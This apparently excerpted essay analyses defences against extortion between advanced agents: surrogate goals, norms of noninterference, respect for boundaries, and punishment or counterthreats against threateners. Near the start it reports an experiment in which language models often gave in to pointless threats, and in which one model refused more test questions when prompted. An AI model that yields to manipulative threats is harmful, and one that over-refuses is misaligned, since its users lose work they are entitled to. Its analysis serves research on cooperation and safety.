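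| Method | Typical change in the chance of acting to save the money |
|---|---|
| Three-step procedure | 1 to 5 percentage points at most, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A bit over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step procedure barely changed responses to ordinary threats and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. The simple prompt made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on some of those tests, mainly because the model refused more questions, but it did not affect GPT-4.

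In early trials, before the models had a surrogate goal, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. One pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers had to add instructions to ignore such threats, because otherwise they could not have distinguished a surrogate goal from general gullibility.

The models named in the paper are GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all now several generations old. The researchers did the fine-tuning in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. The scores are therefore a poor guide to what current models would do, although the three-step procedure doesn't depend on a particular model.

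The experiment tested whether a target can treat the two kinds of threat alike, which deflection requires. It did not test whether threateners would switch from one kind to the other, because no threatener chose between them. The models' only options were to give in or refuse. A real target might answer a hostile advertising campaign with its own advertisements, but it is unclear what the equivalent answer to a bonfire would be.

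### When threateners keep to the original threat

The threatener may know things about its own situation that make torture the better threat. For example, it might already own the hardware, or it might have to explain a bonfire to its allies. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a surrogate goal that looks neutral to the target can then fail to attract the threat. The target can offer a larger bonus, but this weakens its bargaining position, because a threatener that loses less by carrying out its threat can hold out for more.

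*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann 2019) models this with a threatener that chooses whichever threat it would lose less by carrying out, and a target that knows these losses only approximately. The table applies the paper's formulas to the running example, assuming that the target's estimate of each loss has a standard deviation of 0.2 units, that a threat has a 70 percent chance of being carried out, and that the threat is fully credible. Without a surrogate goal, the target would expect to lose 35 units through torture.

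| Average saving to the threatener from the harmless threat | Chance that it chooses the harmless threat | Target's expected loss from torture | Target's expected bargaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 17.5 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 | 76% | 8.4 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 2.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 98% | 0.6 | 0.30 |

With these figures, even the largest bonus is easily worth giving, because torture is much worse than a slightly poorer bargain. But if threateners hardly ever carried out their threats, the bargaining loss could outweigh the benefit. Baumann concludes that the target can't make the bargaining loss arbitrarily small and still be confident of deflecting the threat.

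The threatener must also believe that the surrogate goal is real. People show that they want to live by avoiding danger every day, but a well-designed surrogate goal produces no such evidence, because the agent is meant to ignore it until somebody makes a threat. An agent could spend resources on pursuing the goal to demonstrate that it has it, but that would interfere with its other aims. Baumann hopes that designers can build advanced AIs whose goals others can inspect. If they can't, the threatener may disbelieve the target and threaten the copies. The target still cares about the copies and responds as it would have without the surrogate goal, so it is no worse off. An agent that had followed Fred's analyst would refuse and let the copies suffer.

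A threatener might also threaten torture and waste together to make its demand more frightening, or overlook the surrogate goal through incompetence. Oesterheld and colleagues mention that the target could commit to giving in somewhat less often to threats against its original goal, which would make the harmless threat more attractive. But a threatener that doesn't know about the surrogate goal would then be refused more often, and in the running example each refusal leads to the torture of ten copies.

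### Would both sides bargain as before?

A surrogate goal works only if everybody treats a threat to burn money as seriously as a threat of torture, and the people who design or instruct the target have a reason not to. By their own values, they lose nothing when the target resists a threat to burn money, so they may make the target a little more stubborn, or choose a more stubborn one next time. Once the threatener notices, it does better to go back to threatening torture. Threateners may also be tempted to threaten to burn money in cases where they would never have dared to threaten torture.

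The problem is smaller when the agent that holds the surrogate goal makes all the later decisions, because it bargains as if a harmless failure were a disaster. Two people in a dispute could get a similar effect by hiring lawyers and paying them as if a harmless failure were a disaster. The lawyers would then ignore a client who told them never to give in. But a client who knew that little was really at stake could still choose a more aggressive lawyer at the start.

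The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda considers two conditions that a rival might insist on before joining the scheme. Under "participation independence", an agent makes the same demands as it would if the rival hadn't joined. Under "foreknowledge independence", it makes the same demands as it would if it had known beforehand that the rival wouldn't join. Suppose an agent demands 60 percent of some resource whether or not its rival joins, but only because it expected the scheme to soften any conflict. If it had known that the rival would stay out, it would have demanded 50 percent. This agent meets the first condition but not the second.

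Researchers disagree about whether foreknowledge independence is necessary. If it is, whether the surrogate goal comes before or after the demands matters a great deal. A target that adopts the goal first will set its demands as though failure would be terrible. If its designers set the demands first and add the goal afterwards, they choose the demands knowing that failure will do them no harm, which gives a rival reason to reject the arrangement.

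## Can a norm of noninterference prevent these threats?

A surrogate goal makes failed threats harmless but leaves extortion as profitable as before. A shared norm could do more if it gave threateners a reason not to make threats at all. A noninterventionist norm is a shared rule that agents do not interfere in one another's domains or use harm to make demands about those domains. An agent's domain is whatever it is entitled to control as it likes, such as its body, territory and computers. "Noninterference" can mean at least three rules, which differ on whether they permit simulated torture.

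### Trespass, threats and disregard

The simplest rule forbids trespass, which means acting inside another agent's domain. The threatener in the running example doesn't break this rule, because it runs the ten copies on its own hardware and the target hands over the resources itself. The threatener may have trespassed to get the scan, but a scan can be obtained without trespass, as when the aliens in Fred's story only picked up a radio signal. The rule even protects the threatener, because a target that broke into its computers to free the copies would be trespassing.

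The rule would forbid the torture if a mind's domain included its copies, but the threatener could then create new minds that copy nobody and torture those. Giving every simulated mind its own domain would close this gap, because torturing any of them would then be trespass, with or without a demand. But a simulated mind exists entirely inside someone else's computer, so its domain would lie within another, and the agents would have to agree on whose claim takes priority.

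A rule against threats forbids using harm to make demands about another agent's domain. In the running example, the threatener breaks this rule by making the demand, regardless of where the copies run, whether they can feel or whether they exist. Torture without a demand doesn't break the rule. The target would also break it by threatening to retaliate, unless the agents make an exception for punishing violations.

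Under a rule of disregard, agents don't let events in another's domain change their own conduct. The target may still mind what happens to the copies, but it acts as though it didn't know about them. This is in effect a shared refusal policy, and if more than ten in eleven targets follow it, indiscriminate threats lose money. Taken literally, the rule also forbids paying a neighbour to turn his music down. It also forbids outsiders from punishing a threatener for what it does on its own computers, so a group that follows it strictly can't fully enforce the rule against threats.

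| Rule | Threatening torture | Torture without a demand | Paying the threatener | Breaking in to free the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trespass | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden |
| No threats | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disregard | Allowed, but pointless | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The table assumes that copies have no domains of their own.

### How a boundary changes the bargain

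A rule against threats needs a baseline so that agents can tell a demand backed by harm from an ordinary offer. Andrew Critch, who works on AI and game theory, suggests in *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) that boundaries can supply one. He uses "boundary" to mean a layer that actually separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border.

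The best-known bargaining solutions start from a disagreement point, which is what each side gets if the talks fail, and treat it as fixed. In practice it may change. For example, a person threatened during a business negotiation may call the police instead of going home. Critch argues that the disagreement point is stable only if something protects it, so that each side can walk away safely.

In the running example, the payment depends heavily on the choice of disagreement point. Suppose the demand isn't fixed at 10, and the two sides use the Nash solution, which maximizes the product of their gains. If both go home when the talks fail, there is nothing to bargain over and the target pays nothing. If the threatener tortures the copies when the talks fail, the threatener ends up at −1 and the target at −50. A payment of *x* then gains the threatener *x* + 1 and the target 50 − *x*, and the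 product is largest when *x* is 24.5. With a hundred copies, the payment would be 245. So even though the Nash solution treats both sides alike, the threatener gains by making the fallback worse for the target.

One could instead try to change the bargaining method. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor starts from a solution in which each player picks a fallback strategy, and the two strategies played against each other determine the disagreement point. Diffractor proposes alternatives that depend less on threats, but treats the problem as open.

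When neither a barrier nor a custom protects what the agents would have if bargaining failed, Critch asks whether they would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, before they knew their positions. If so, he thinks they might already have agreed in effect, without communicating. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes similar reasoning for an agent that follows updateless decision theory. Such an agent might never extort anyone, even when it could profit, because before it knew its position, it was as likely to be a target as a threatener. This reasoning requires the agent to believe that its choice is closely correlated with the choices of others.

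The running example gives this argument some support. When 30 percent of targets concede, the threatener gains 2.3 per threat and the target loses 38 on average. An agent would prefer a world with such threats only if it were more than 94 percent sure of being the threatener. But support for the norm is weakest when every target concedes. The threatener then gains exactly what the target loses, so any agent that thinks it is more likely than not to be the threatener prefers a world with threats.

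Critch's examples of norms that protect the fallback include one against threatening violence and one that lets people act as they please at home. These norms are usually compatible, but they conflict when the threatener can carry out its threat at home.

### Would distant agents converge on respect for boundaries?

In 2023, Critch extended his argument, under the name "acausal normalcy", to agents that can't communicate and can only reason about one another. In the usual story about such agents, humanity simulates an alien civilization that is simulating humanity, and so on, until they settle on a bargain. Humanity might make some paperclips for aliens who value them, and the aliens might give some animals happy lives in return. Critch thinks deals between pairs are a poor guide to what such agents would do. A civilization that works out what a great many others want can expect all of them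 to reward it at once. Civilizations can also help decide what the others tolerate, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade.

Critch adds that reasoning about norms takes much less computation than nested simulation, and that it need not go round in circles. He relies here on a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that everyone in a group keeps a norm, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Suppose the agents are disposed to keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of *x* would make *x* true. In symbols, □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. Then they keep it:

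1. If *x* is true, it is true whether or not it is provable, so *x* → (□*x* → *x*).
2. A proof of *x* therefore yields a proof of □*x* → *x*.
3. By the agents' disposition, a proof of □*x* → *x* makes *x* true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □*x* → *x*.
5. Steps 1 to 4 are a proof of □*x* → *x*, so that statement is provable.
6. By the agents' disposition again, *x* is true.

The lemma shows that agents can rely on each other's good behavior without an endless regress of simulations. But it assumes they already have the disposition that produces this behavior, and it gives a threatener without that disposition no reason to acquire it.

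Critch's main candidate for a widely shared norm is respect for boundaries, which means getting consent before crossing one. Under this norm, for example, alien civilizations should get humanity's consent before visiting Earth. He defers the full argument, and he doubts that such norms are compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically.

Critch (2026) supplies more of the argument in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*. He begins with two people who have to meet in Paris tomorrow but can't contact each other. Both will probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because each expects the other to choose the obvious answer. He then imagines asking members of every kind of civilization whether stealing is good or bad, if they were all trying to give the most common answer. He defines stealing roughly as taking things from inside another agent's boundaries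 without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what.

Critch thinks the answer would be "bad". Any group that makes plans needs some stable control over its resources, and the same is true of groups of groups, so the norm helps civilizations grow at every scale. An equally short argument for the opposite norm is hard to think of, and everyone can notice this difference and expect others to notice it too. By similar reasoning, Critch concludes that it is bad for one civilization to threaten another with lethal force to take its resources or make it abandon its values.

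This claim is about what agents would say in an imaginary game, and a threatener could give the right answer and still send its demand. Critch stresses that recognizing a norm is different from following it. In his example, "good" could be the common answer about some behavior even if only 1 percent of the population followed the norm, as long as hardly anyone held the opposite one. He also uses "bad" to mean only that something counts against an action, so his argument doesn't settle when an exception is justified.

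Some readers doubted the answer. One objected that the question lumps together stealing from one's own group and stealing from outsiders, which a civilization that robs outsiders would treat as separate questions. Critch replied that theft between groups is the same thing at a larger scale, though he suspects most would agree that robbing outsiders is less bad.

Another commenter imagined a planet that a single superintelligence has conquered and filled with agents loyal to it. These agents constantly take resources from each other, because waiting for permission would be wasteful. They might approve of stealing, or never think of it as a moral issue.

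A commenter also asked why the argument should apply to civilizations that can't affect each other. This is a serious problem for applying the argument to threats that nobody sends. Theft within a civilization disrupts its plans, but torturing copies of minds it will never meet disrupts nothing it depends on. Critch doubts that the distinction will matter in the end, but he doesn't show what would select against such behavior.

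### Norms among powerful civilizations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less specific about what the norms would be in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", meaning one or more entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of advanced civilizations, superintelligent AIs, the makers of a simulation that contains humanity, or a god. His main practical conclusion is that any superintelligence people build should respect whatever norms the host has.

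Bostrom describes several ways in which such norms could arise. Advanced societies might come to share values as they develop. Those that can meet could work out rules as people do, while those that can't might model each other's choices and base their own on what they expect. Even societies that are fighting might favour a common norm, just as two countries at war may both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

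He suggests that each member may have a "purview" where it can pursue its own preferences, within limits set by the wider order. A purview is similar to a domain, but it doesn't guarantee noninterference. The host might allow a member to do anything on its own computers, or it might forbid torture everywhere.

Bostrom also explains how the host could influence places it can't reach. It can predict how distant agents will behave and, depending on the prediction, do things in its own territory that those agents care about. It could reward good conduct this way, but a threat of simulated torture works the same way. Distant agents could therefore use the method either to enforce a norm against extortion or to practise extortion.

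Such norms may also favour the powerful. Bostrom lists ways to weight votes, including one vote per person, one per civilization, one per joule of usable energy, and more votes for stronger or older civilizations. He warns newcomers not to insist on the scheme they find fairest, and says the norms may reflect preferences weighted by power or resources. If they do, a few strong agents that expect to make threats but never receive them could outvote everyone else.

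A norm that protects existing domains also protects whatever strong agents took before the norm existed. An agent that had seized most of the available computers would keep them, along with the right to run what it liked on them. The norm does even less for those who can't bargain, because strong agents need the cooperation of their peers but not of minds they can switch off. This includes the simulated copies, which have the most at stake but no say in the norm.

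*Convergence and Compromise*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, says it is not obvious that a legal system that reliably prevented the worst threats would be both stable and acceptable to everyone. It also notes that agents with the best values may be the least willing to threaten others. They could then lose most of their resources to extortion, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

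### Punishing the threat

If agreement alone doesn't restrain a threatener, the others can punish it. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. When 30 percent of targets concede, the threatener gains 2.3 per threat, so an expected penalty above 2.3 removes the profit. If every target concedes, the expected penalty must be above 10. The table shows how large the penalty itself must be, depending on which threats are punished.

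| Share of targets conceding | Threatener's gain per threat | Penalty needed if it follows every threat | Penalty needed if it follows half of all threats | Penalty needed if it follows only torture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 5.6 | 11.2 | 14 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 8.9 | 17.8 | 89 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 20 | No penalty is enough |

The last column shows why punishing torture isn't enough. A threatener whose targets nearly always give in rarely has to torture anyone, so it rarely faces the penalty. *Factors of extortion scenarios* mentions the alternative of punishing the threat itself, even if the threatener doesn't carry it out.

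Prohibiting the threats themselves also makes violations easier to detect. Outsiders may never find a simulation on a private computer, and they couldn't easily tell whether the minds in it were suffering. But a threatener has to announce an ordinary threat to its target, and the target can report it. Investigators then need to establish only who sent the demand. They don't have to find the simulations or settle whether they are conscious, so they can punish bluffers too.

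The threatener will try to keep the target quiet. Kidnappers tell families not to call the police, and a threatener can promise to torture the copies if anyone else hears of the demand. If targets that give in stay silent and only those that refuse report the threat, the penalties have to be as large as those in the last column. A target might be able to report safely after giving in, but not if the threatener may have kept the scan. A rival could also forge a demand to get an innocent agent punished. Reporting offers no protection against acausal threats that a target works out for itself, because there is no message to show anyone.

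### Counterthreats and escalation

A target strong enough to punish the threatener may not need outsiders to do it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives Bob his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it whenever she presses hers, her button in effect destroys $2,500 of her money and $11,000 of his. She still stands to gain $1,000, but her potential loss rises from $500 to $2,500, so the ratio of gain to loss falls from 2 to 0.4. The harm she can do for each dollar she loses falls from $20 to $4.40.

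With Bob's counterthreat, Alice profits only if more than 71 percent of people like him would pay, up from a third. But Bob also has slightly more reason to give in, because refusing could lose him $11,000 instead of $10,000. Once Alice has pressed her button, pressing his own would only lose him another $1,000, so his counterthreat has a credibility problem much like that of her threat. The essay suggests that people find it easier to commit to counterthreats because they are retaliating.

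Counterthreats can make a failed threat much worse. Suppose the target in the running example is bound to answer torture by destroying 20 units of the threatener's property, losing 5 itself. If 30 percent of targets concede, the threatener now loses an average of 11.7 per threat, so a sensible threatener stops making them. But if it had already bound itself to carry out the threat, a refusal leaves it at −21 and the target at −55, and the ten copies still suffer. The threatener might also have prepared a reply, such as torturing a hundred more copies if the target strikes back, which would lose it another 10 and the target another 500.

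Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on Critch's post, describes conflict as a ladder of this kind. Each failed bargain leads to a harsher one in which the parties respect fewer boundaries.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* warns that preparing counterthreats may look the same as preparing threats. A target that stockpiled scans of its rivals to punish them would alarm everyone, whatever it said about its motives. If it punished a threatener by torturing copies, it would violate the norm itself. Confiscating property or refusing to trade is a better penalty, although neither works against an agent that is out of reach and wants nothing from anyone. The essay suggests that fear of prosecution may be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare in human society, and that it could be worth ensuring that future agents remain vulnerable enough to be deterred.

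### Who pays for enforcement?

Potential targets can also pledge to defend one another. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers a version of Alice's button that destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten don't cooperate, she can extort them one at a time without being punished, as ransomware gangs perhaps do. But if all ten punish her for threatening any one of them, she has as much to lose as she did when threatening Bob and less to gain from each victim.

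Such alliances are more reliable when their members object to extortion itself, not only to a particular harm. If agents opposed only the harms they cared about themselves, few would defend an agent that hates non-prime heaps of pebbles from a threat to make some. Objecting to extortion itself protects agents with unusual values, but the objection may not extend to threats that people regard as justified retaliation.

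Enforcement is a public good, meaning it benefits even those who contribute nothing. Suppose a hundred targets each expect one threat, with an average loss of 38 units. Each can contribute 10 units to policing, and each contribution prevents one of the hundred threats, with the benefit spread evenly. If all contribute, each gives up 10 units and avoids a loss of 38. But a single contribution saves the contributor only 0.38 units, so each does better by leaving the policing to others, and if all of them reason this way, nobody contributes.

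A bloc of 27 targets acting as one would save 10.26 from each contribution of 10, so it would do best to fund all the policing itself. The other 73 targets would be protected without contributing. This makes enforcement more likely, but it also gives the largest party control over enforcement.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* likewise predicts that the agents most vulnerable to extortion will contribute most, and it leaves open whether the average agent would find the effort worthwhile. The same temptation can undermine shared promises. According to the essay, the major Western powers all signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms, but only the United States and Britain kept it.

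Agents can overcome this if each agrees to contribute on condition that the others do. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a stylized example in which people can either run simulations of themselves or fund something that everybody values. Each person gets a utility of 1 without an agreement and 1,000 with one. But the agreement must be enforceable, and it requires goals that people share. A threatener won't join because it doesn't share the goal of preventing threats.

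### Torture without a demand

Suppose an agent tortures ten minds on its own computers for its own reasons and makes no demands. It doesn't break the rule against threats, and it doesn't trespass unless the minds have domains of their own. A strict norm of noninterference protects the agent, because forcing it to stop would be interference. Critch argues that widely shared norms would be tolerant and leave civilizations some freedom to explore their own ideas of goodness. This tolerance is attractive, but it becomes a problem if a civilization decides that torture is good.

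The gap also gives threateners a way around the norm. If explicit demands bring punishment, a threatener can start the torture without demanding anything and let it be known that it listens to offers. A compassionate target may then offer something to make it stop. Outsiders would have to judge whether the threatener would have tortured anyone if nobody had been likely to make an offer, and that depends on its motives.

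The case for letting outsiders rescue the victims is that domains exist to let agents live as they choose, and a mind under torture has no such freedom. Most people think that a right to privacy at home doesn't cover beating a child there, and it is hard to see why owning a computer should give someone more power over the minds inside it. Critch also thinks most civilizations would call it bad to permanently exclude a whole class of intelligent systems from the agents others might cooperate with. If copies are among those agents, their boundaries deserve respect too.

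The veil of ignorance supports rescue as well, if the copies are included behind it. Suppose the torturer gains 1 from torturing the ten copies for pleasure, and each copy loses 5. A mind with an equal chance of being any of the eleven would expect to lose about 4.5 if the norm protected the torturer. An agent that can't tell whether it is an original or a copy already faces this kind of uncertainty.

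### Rescue as a pretext

An agent that wants a rival's computers can always claim that minds are suffering inside them, and the owner may be unable to prove otherwise. Honest rescuers can easily be wrong too. Suppose that one private computer in a hundred contains tortured minds, and that a test detects 90 percent of these but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the rest. Only about 15 percent of the alarms would be real, so a rescuer that attacked after every alarm would direct most of its attacks at innocent owners.

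An exception for rescue could also allow the threats it was meant to end. A strong agent could demand 10 units from a weaker one and threaten to invade and free the weaker agent's simulated minds if it refused. If the strong agent didn't care about those minds, the demand would be extortion, but it would look like enforcement. Bostrom makes the related point that outsiders to a war between countries can help both sides by sending aid, promoting the laws of war and proposing settlements, but that clumsy meddling can do harm and may draw them into the fighting.

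The agents could limit the exception by requiring evidence from inspectors who have no stake in the result, and by allowing a rescuer to stop the torture but not to keep any hardware or territory. Inspection is itself a kind of intrusion, so all the agents, including the strongest, would have to agree to it in advance and on the same terms. A rescuer that can't keep anything has much less reason to invent victims. But it also bears all the losses from a rescue that benefits someone else, so agents that care only a little about copies will leave rescues to others.

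Buying the victims' freedom avoids the use of force. Forethought expects that a minority who care about digital minds could bargain with an indifferent majority to improve those minds' lives, if doing so took few resources. In the example, any price between 1 and 50 would leave both the torturer and a compassionate buyer better off. Forethought also gives paying to free a caged bird as a simple case of trade for moral reasons. But if bird-catchers learn that people will pay for this, they have a reason to cage more birds, and making a copy is much easier than catching a bird.
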